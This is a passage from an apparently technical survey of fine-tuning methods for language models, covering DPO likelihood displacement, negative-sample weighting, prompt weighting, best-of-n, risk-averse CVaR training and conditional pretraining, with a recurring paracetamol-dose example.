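Some developers set the upper clipping limit higher than the lower one. Pala and colleagues, for example, used an upper limit of 0.28 and a lower limit of 0.2 in all their runs. The upper limit restricts only tokens that are not yet likely. A token at 1% probability stops at 1.2% with a limit of 0.2, or at 1.28% with a limit of 0.28. Neither limit affects a token at 90%, because it can't rise by even 20%. Raising the upper limit therefore lets unusual tokens in good responses gain more probability. This strengthens some positive updates but, unlike a larger weight on all of them, could help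 preserve diversity. Since Pala and colleagues never varied the limits, their results don't show how much asymmetric clipping contributed.

### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO pairs a push up on each chosen response with a push down on a rejected one, but this doesn't settle how hard to push on each. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement.

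Suppose the policy gives the good paracetamol answer (the chosen response) 50% of the time and the harmful answer (the rejected one) 25% of the time. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training cuts the good answer to 25% and the harmful one to 1%, the loss drops to 0.08, even though the policy now gives the good answer half as often. The remaining 74% of the probability goes to responses outside the pair, which can also happen under IPO.

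DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response because responses in a network share weights. If each response had its own adjustable number, every DPO step would raise the chosen one. But "Adults can take up to 4 grams a day" and "Adults can take up to 40 grams a day" differ only in the number, so training strongly against the second can also make the first less likely. The risk is greatest when the two responses are similar and the data is old, because the loss keeps pushing the rejected response's probability down long after the policy has stopped producing it. Adding a term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response counteracts this drop, and amounts to giving positive samples more weight.

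### Scores from judges and reward models

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically. With a reward model, a negative advantage means only that a response scored low relative to the others in its batch, as Zhu and colleagues note. In a group of four good answers, about two score below the mean, and a fivefold weight on negative samples would push those two down five times as hard. If the baseline were instead the score of a good-enough reference response, a negative advantage would always mean that a response scored below that reference. But training would then only push up the answers in a good group, which brings back the random drift of positive-only training.

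Extra weight on negative samples also changes the goal of training when rewards are graded. Suppose one style of answer always scores at the group mean, while another scores one point above it half the time and one point below it the other half. Both styles have an average advantage of 0. If negative advantages are multiplied by five, the variable style averages −2, so training favours the consistent one. The weight then works like a penalty ratio, except that the zero point is the group mean, which moves as the policy improves.

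Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, tested such weights on open-ended medical questions. They trained Qwen3 8B with a reward that combined correct format, overlap with the words of a reference answer, similarity in meaning, and an AI judge's score. Responses at or above the group's mean reward counted as positive. These are the results on one of their two test sets, with each measure running from 0 to 1:

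| Training | Word overlap | Similarity in meaning | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.186 | 0.783 | 0.649 |
| Positive samples only | 0.147 | 0.688 | 0.783 |
| Negative samples only | 0.194 | 0.792 | 0.544 |

Which method looks best depends on the measure. On the other test set, the judge again gave negative-only training the lowest score, though by a smaller margin (0.702, against 0.738 and 0.744).

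Zeng and colleagues then varied the weights on that second set and concluded that negative samples should count five times as much as positive ones. The two runs with this ratio scored 0.335 and 0.337 on word overlap, compared with 0.301 for equal weights. But this comparison omits the judge's score, the one measure on which negative-only training came last. Two entries for GRPO on the same test set also differ by 0.011, about a third of the gain. When the negative weight was 5, the reward fluctuated strongly late in training. Their final method keeps the negative weight fixed and varies the positive one with the policy's entropy.

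Unreliable labels are another reason for caution, at least when training reuses a fixed set of responses. If negative labels count w times as much as positive ones, as with KTO's weights, the net direct effect is to push a good answer down once raters reject it more than 1/(1 + w) of the time. That threshold is 17% at w = 5 and 9% at the tenfold ratio of Weighted-REINFORCE. Raters' agreement rates suggest that 13 to 25% of judgements go against the more popular response. Ratios that worked with a mathematics checker could therefore train a policy away from good answers when the labels come from people. This problem doesn't arise with fresh samples and two-valued labels, because only a response's average reward relative to the others matters.

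The value of diversity also depends on the task. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, which suits settings where a checker can pick out the right solution. Someone who asks about paracetamol sees only one answer, so pass@1 matters more to them. On pass@1, negative-only training was no better than GRPO on any of the three benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Preserving the original range of responses can also be a drawback when some of them are dangerous. A policy that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one over 256 conversations.

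## What changes when the sampling is altered instead of the reward?

A policy that gives a dangerous paracetamol dose once in 10,000 responses almost never gives training a chance to correct it. Suppose a harmful answer appears with probability p and costs k. The average cost per response is the signal that training can learn from, and the noise is the standard deviation of that cost:

signal = k · p

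noise = k · √(p · (1 − p))

When p is 1 in 10,000, a penalty of 1 gives a signal of 0.0001 and noise of 0.01. Raising the penalty to 100 multiplies both by 100, so the signal is still one-hundredth of the noise. Sampling more responses improves the ratio, which grows with the square root of the number of responses. The signal equals the noise at 10,000 responses and is ten times as large at a million.

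(A heavier penalty can help when the rest of the reward adds noise of its own. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising k from 1 to 100 lifts the ratio from 0.0001 to 0.007. But no penalty can lift it above 0.01.)

Under GRPO, about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains one of these harmful answers, and the other 1,249 provide no training signal about it. In a group that does contain one, k again has no effect on the advantages if the other seven responses all score the same.

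### Finding more bad samples

Developers can look for prompts that provoke the behaviour. If adversarial prompts raise the share of harmful responses to 20%, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one. This introduces bias by changing the mix of prompts. Suppose k is 19, so that refusing scores better when the risk of harm is above 5%, and half the training prompts are adversarial. A policy that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart faces an average risk of 10% and does best by refusing everything, even though answering ordinary prompts is almost perfectly safe. Training also covers only the weaknesses found in the search for adversarial prompts.

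Another remedy is to oversample harmful responses and then reduce their weight. Suppose the developer draws from a source in which half the responses are harmful, so the chance of harm is q = 0.5 instead of p. Multiplying the weight of each harmful response by p/q, or 1/5,000, restores the original average. The noise per sample becomes

k · p · √((1 − q) / q)

which equals the signal when q is 0.5, so one sample now does the work of 10,000. The developer has to know how likely the policy was to write each response, and for long texts these probability ratios vary so much that developers often cap them, which brings back some bias. No weight can make up for a kind of harmful answer that is missing from the source. Samples from another source also carry the instability of off-policy negative updates.

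Without the weights, oversampling effectively changes the reward. Harmful responses then count about 10,000 times as much relative to good ones as before, which has the same average effect as multiplying k by 10,000, but with far less noise.

Drawing more samples on selected prompts is the mildest of these changes. If a prompt produces harm 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one harmful response is 8% in a group of eight samples, 47% in a group of 64, and 92% in a group of 256. If every prompt keeps the same total weight, the larger groups leave the average update of a plain policy gradient unchanged. They do change GRPO's average update, because a lone bad response in a group of M has an advantage of −√(M − 1). For very rare failures, the average push against the bad response is therefore three times as strong with groups of 64 as with groups of eight.

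### Weighting prompts by how often the policy fails

The same shortage arises when good responses are rare. If the policy solves a problem with a small probability s, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is about M · s, and GRPO learns nothing from a group with no successes. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) keeps the sampling unchanged and gives more weight to prompts that the policy usually fails.

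With right-or-wrong rewards, the update for a prompt is a weight times the difference between two average directions: the one that makes its right responses more likely and the one that makes its wrong responses more likely. The weight depends only on the share of right responses in the group:

| Method | Weight when 1 of 16 is right | Weight when 8 of 16 are right | Weight when 15 of 16 are right |
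|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| GRPO | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Uniform-R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plateau-R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Sqrt-R | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Linear-R | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The last three methods, the asymmetric ones, also learn from groups with no correct response. Linear-R and Sqrt-R give every response in such a group an advantage of −1, and Plateau-R gives −0.5.

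Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a base model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Before training, it solved 2.5% of the test problems. The asymmetric methods raised this to about 80%, while GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R reached about 74%. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results. All the methods performed alike for the first 150 to 200 steps, after which only the asymmetric ones kept improving, presumably on the hard problems that remained. Uniform-R also gives hard problems full weight, but it weights nearly solved problems just as heavily, so the weight on hard problems relative to easier ones seems to matter.

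The gain depended on the model starting out weak. On primary-school mathematics, where Llama 3.1 8B began at 1.3%, Plateau-R only slightly beat GRPO. Heckel and colleagues had to ignore groups in which every answer was wrong for the first 50 to 100 steps, because those groups would have dominated the update. For two models that could already reason and started at 30 to 40%, every weighting worked equally well.

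Their theory fits this pattern. When the total weight is fixed, GRPO's weighting needs the fewest updates to reach a given success rate. If one also counts the samples drawn while waiting for a success, Sqrt-R is the fastest.

None of this helps against rare harm. If a harmless response counts as a success, a group with one harmful response among 16 belongs in the last column of the table, where Linear-R has only a quarter of GRPO's weight. A developer worried about rare harm would instead need to put the most weight on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right, which Heckel and colleagues did not test.

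### Best-of-n

A developer can also leave the policy untrained and return the best of n samples when it is in use. For the paracetamol prompt with a perfect judge, best-of-4 returns a harmful answer only when all four samples are harmful, which happens 0.25⁴ or 0.4% of the time. It returns a refusal 5.9% of the time and a good answer 93.8% of the time. In general, the chance of returning response y is

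F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

where F(y) is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower.

This formula depends only on ranks, so an increasing transformation of a single score doesn't change the result, but transforming several scores before adding them can reorder the totals. In the earlier example with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, the raw sum ranks the harmful answer first, and best-of-4 would return it 68% of the time. The log-sigmoid sum ranks it last, and the figure is again 0.4%.

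Many papers state the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. For best-of-4 it gives 0.64, while the true divergence in the paracetamol example is 0.49. The gap grows with n. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6, but the true divergence in this example can't exceed 0.69, its value when the model always gives the good answer. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with long free-form text, but not for short answers with few possible values.

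Best-of-n improves answers a lot relative to how far it moves the policy. Training on the raw scores with β set to 0.46 would also move the policy by 0.49, and would give 94.0% good answers, 5.3% refusals and 0.6% harmful answers, almost the same as best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues also show that the win rate against the original policy is at most n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few samples.

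The result is different when the judge is imperfect. Suppose it ranks one in 25 harmful answers above every good one, and these misranked answers make up 1% of the samples. Best-of-4 returns one of them 3.9% of the time, and best-of-64 does so 47% of the time. Like harder training, drawing more samples makes the model more likely to return an answer the judge has misranked.

If no two responses tie and each one is unlikely, best-of-n is also exactly equivalent to a change of reward. Its distribution is proportional to π0(y) · F(y)^(n − 1), where F(y) is the response's percentile among the original policy's responses. This is the best policy for the reward log F(y) with β = 1/(n − 1). The spacing of the reward model's scores does not affect this reward.

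### Training on the selected responses

Best-of-n multiplies the compute needed for every answer by n. To avoid this extra compute each time, developers can train the policy to imitate the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the imitation is perfect, two rounds of best-of-4 give the same policy as best-of-16. In practice, each round learns from a finite number of samples, and training only on the selected responses tends to reduce diversity, as Zhu and colleagues measured.

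Best-of-n keeps a response from every group, even when every response in the group is harmful, whereas rejection sampling in the stricter sense keeps only responses that pass a check. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) show that when answers are either right or wrong, training only on right answers, averaged within each question, maximises the average of log s, where s is the policy's success probability on each question. A plain policy gradient maximises the average of s itself, and GRPO comes close to maximising the average of 2 · arcsin(√s).

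The slopes of these functions show how the methods divide their effort. At a success rate of 1%, a small gain in s is worth 1 to the plain policy gradient, 10 to GRPO and 100 to rejection sampling. At 50% the values are 1, 2 and 2. But the extra attention to hard questions depends on finding right answers to them. With M samples per question, the slope for rejection sampling is

(1 − (1 − s)^M) / s

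which never exceeds M. At a success rate of 0.1%, eight samples give a slope of 8 instead of the 1,000 that log s would imply. If the policy can't produce a right answer at all, as Davis and Recht stress, no version of the method can make progress.

These functions transform a question's success probability, s, not the scores of individual responses. They matter only when improving on one question takes limited model capacity or training time away from another. All three have the same best policy for a single question, and also for many questions if the model is flexible enough to answer them all correctly. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to s itself.

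Two methods with the same objective can also train very differently. Rejection sampling gives each right response a weight of 1/ŝ, where ŝ is the share of right responses in the group, and each wrong response a weight of 0. Linear-R uses the same weights minus 1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update on fresh samples, so the two methods have the same objective. Yet in Heckel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, rejection sampling did significantly worse than every other method compared, including GRPO. The difference must come from noise or from practical details such as clipping.

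### Training for a known sampling procedure

A developer who knows that the finished policy will run with best-of-n can account for this during training. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) define the training objective as the win rate after the sampling procedure is applied, minus the usual KL penalty. They prove that for any such procedure, the policy that is optimal for this objective is also optimal for ordinary training with some transformed reward. However, the right transformation depends on the optimal policy, which is what the developer is trying to find.

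For best-of-n and worst-of-n the problem becomes manageable once the score is replaced by a percentile. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 responses per prompt from the initial policy and let u be the share that a new response beats. No increasing transformation of the reward model's scores can change u, so the missing zero causes no trouble. They then searched by calculation, without training any language model, for functions of u that give a high win rate at each KL divergence. These came close to the best for n = 4:

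best-of-4: reward = e^(10u)

worst-of-4: reward = −e^(−10u)

The first function has 63% of its total range in the top tenth of responses, and the second has 63% in the bottom tenth. When a judge picks the best of four samples, occasional excellent responses help a policy and bad ones do little harm, because the judge discards them.

Worst-of-n describes an attacker who keeps asking until the policy gives a harmful answer. A policy that gives one 5.4% of the time has a 20% chance of doing so at least once in four attempts, so the low end of the reward scale matters most. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid flatten the high end, so they suit worst-of-n better than best-of-n.

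Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM 2 S with PPO on the same two sets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons as Wang and colleagues, and on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger model, PaLM 2 M, to judge the results. Compared with the best of several existing methods, the transformed rewards raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5% on harmlessness.

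The percentile step accounts for some of this, since their method already beat the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness with the plain percentile as the reward and ordinary sampling. Because the transformed reward rises steeply at the top, training also relies on the reward model's ranking of the very best responses, which is where reward hacking causes harm. The method seems less sensitive to the choice of n, since e^(5u) and e^(10u) both beat the existing methods for best-of-2, best-of-4 and best-of-32.

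### Training on the worst responses

Risk-averse training maximises the average score of the worst fraction α of responses, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It guards against bad responses that the model samples by chance, rather than ones an attacker elicits. For the paracetamol prompt with scores of 1, 0 and −1, the average over all responses is 0.25, the average of the worst half is −0.5, and the average of the worst quarter is −1.

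Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a standard identity that turns this choice of samples into a transformation of the score r:

CVaR = the maximum over η of the average of [η − max(η − r, 0)/α]

At the maximum, the threshold η is the score that separates the worst fraction α of responses from the rest. The expression in brackets is flat above the threshold and has a slope of 1/α below it. Training on the worst 5% of responses is therefore an asymmetric penalty with a slope of 20 below η.

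The threshold moves as the policy improves, which does not happen with a fixed transformation. If α = 25% and harmful answers make up 20% of responses, the threshold is the refusal's score of 0. Good answers, refusals and harmful answers then receive rewards of 0, 0 and −4, so training does not favour good answers over refusals. It starts to favour them only when refusals and harmful answers together fall below 25% of responses, because the threshold then rises to 1 and the rewards become 1, −3 and −7.

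*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applies the idea to whole batches. Each update uses only the lowest-scoring fraction of the responses in a batch and lowers their probability in proportion to how far they score below the threshold. Training this way from the start would include few successful responses, so Chaudhary and colleagues begin with a model already fine-tuned on good text, use full batches at first, and gradually shrink them to the worst cases.

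They trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. With GPT-2, the risk-averse policy scored higher than ordinary RLHF on both tasks, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts. One comment that began with an insult scored −3.60. The ordinary policy's continuation scored −3.47 and the risk-averse policy's scored +0.49. A higher score did not always mean better text. After a reviewer had called a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse policy added that the acting "was fantastic and I loved", which would score well on a sentiment classifier but makes little sense.

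Choosing the worst responses across a batch mostly means choosing the hardest prompts, so this version is partly a form of prompt weighting. It also assumes that scores are comparable between prompts, which is reasonable for a toxicity classifier but not for a Bradley-Terry reward model. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the worst fraction separately for each prompt. They also train a single policy that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. They report that this policy performed about as well as policies trained separately for each α, in tests with models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

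Selecting the worst responses only captures harmful ones if the batch contains them. With α at 5%, training uses the worst ten responses in a batch of 200. If the policy gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, only 2% of such batches contain one, and in the rest the worst ten are merely weak. Focusing on the harmful answers alone would require an α of about 1 in 10,000, and about 10,000 responses for each useful sample.

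### Labelling good and bad text

Conditional training lets a model learn from bad text without imitating it later. A classifier labels each piece of training text as good or bad, and the developer puts a marker with that label in front of the text. The model learns to continue both kinds. When the model is used, the developer puts the good marker first.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used this method from the start of pretraining. Their models had 124 million parameters and learned from 3.32 billion tokens, with a marker for every sentence or line of code. The goals were to avoid toxic language and personal information, and to follow a Python style guide. On 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers. The model trained with markers also withstood adversarial prompts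 better. Adding the markers only in a later stage of 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens reduced toxicity much less.

Korbak and colleagues compared four other ways of using the same labels or scores. These included filtering out bad documents, lowering the probability of bad text directly, and weighting each piece of text by e^(score/β). They measured general ability by how closely a model's output matched that of GPT-3, a much larger model. On toxicity, conditional training had the lowest score and the closest match to GPT-3. Filtering did better on Python style. In every task, the classifier or tool that supplied the labels also scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce bad text that it misses.

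Both conditional training and weighting by e^(score/β) correspond to reward changes, at least in theory. The weighting gives the best policy for that score under a KL penalty, because the formula for that policy uses the same weights. Sampling after the good marker conditions the original policy on the response being good. Wang and colleagues derived their reward, log P(good | y), from the same aim. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, builds on this link to describe alignment in general as conditioning a language model on evidence of what people prefer.

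Reward training with a lower β can move a policy far beyond the original data, while conditioning on a "good" marker only filters what the data already contain. If good answers and refusals both count as good, the paracetamol policy would still refuse about a third of the time. But conditional training doesn't select for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier approves one in 25 harmful answers, those answers make up 1.3% of the text labelled good, and a model that has learned the labels perfectly gives them 1.3% of the time. Best-of-64 returned harmful answers 47% of the time when the judge ranked the same share of them at the top.
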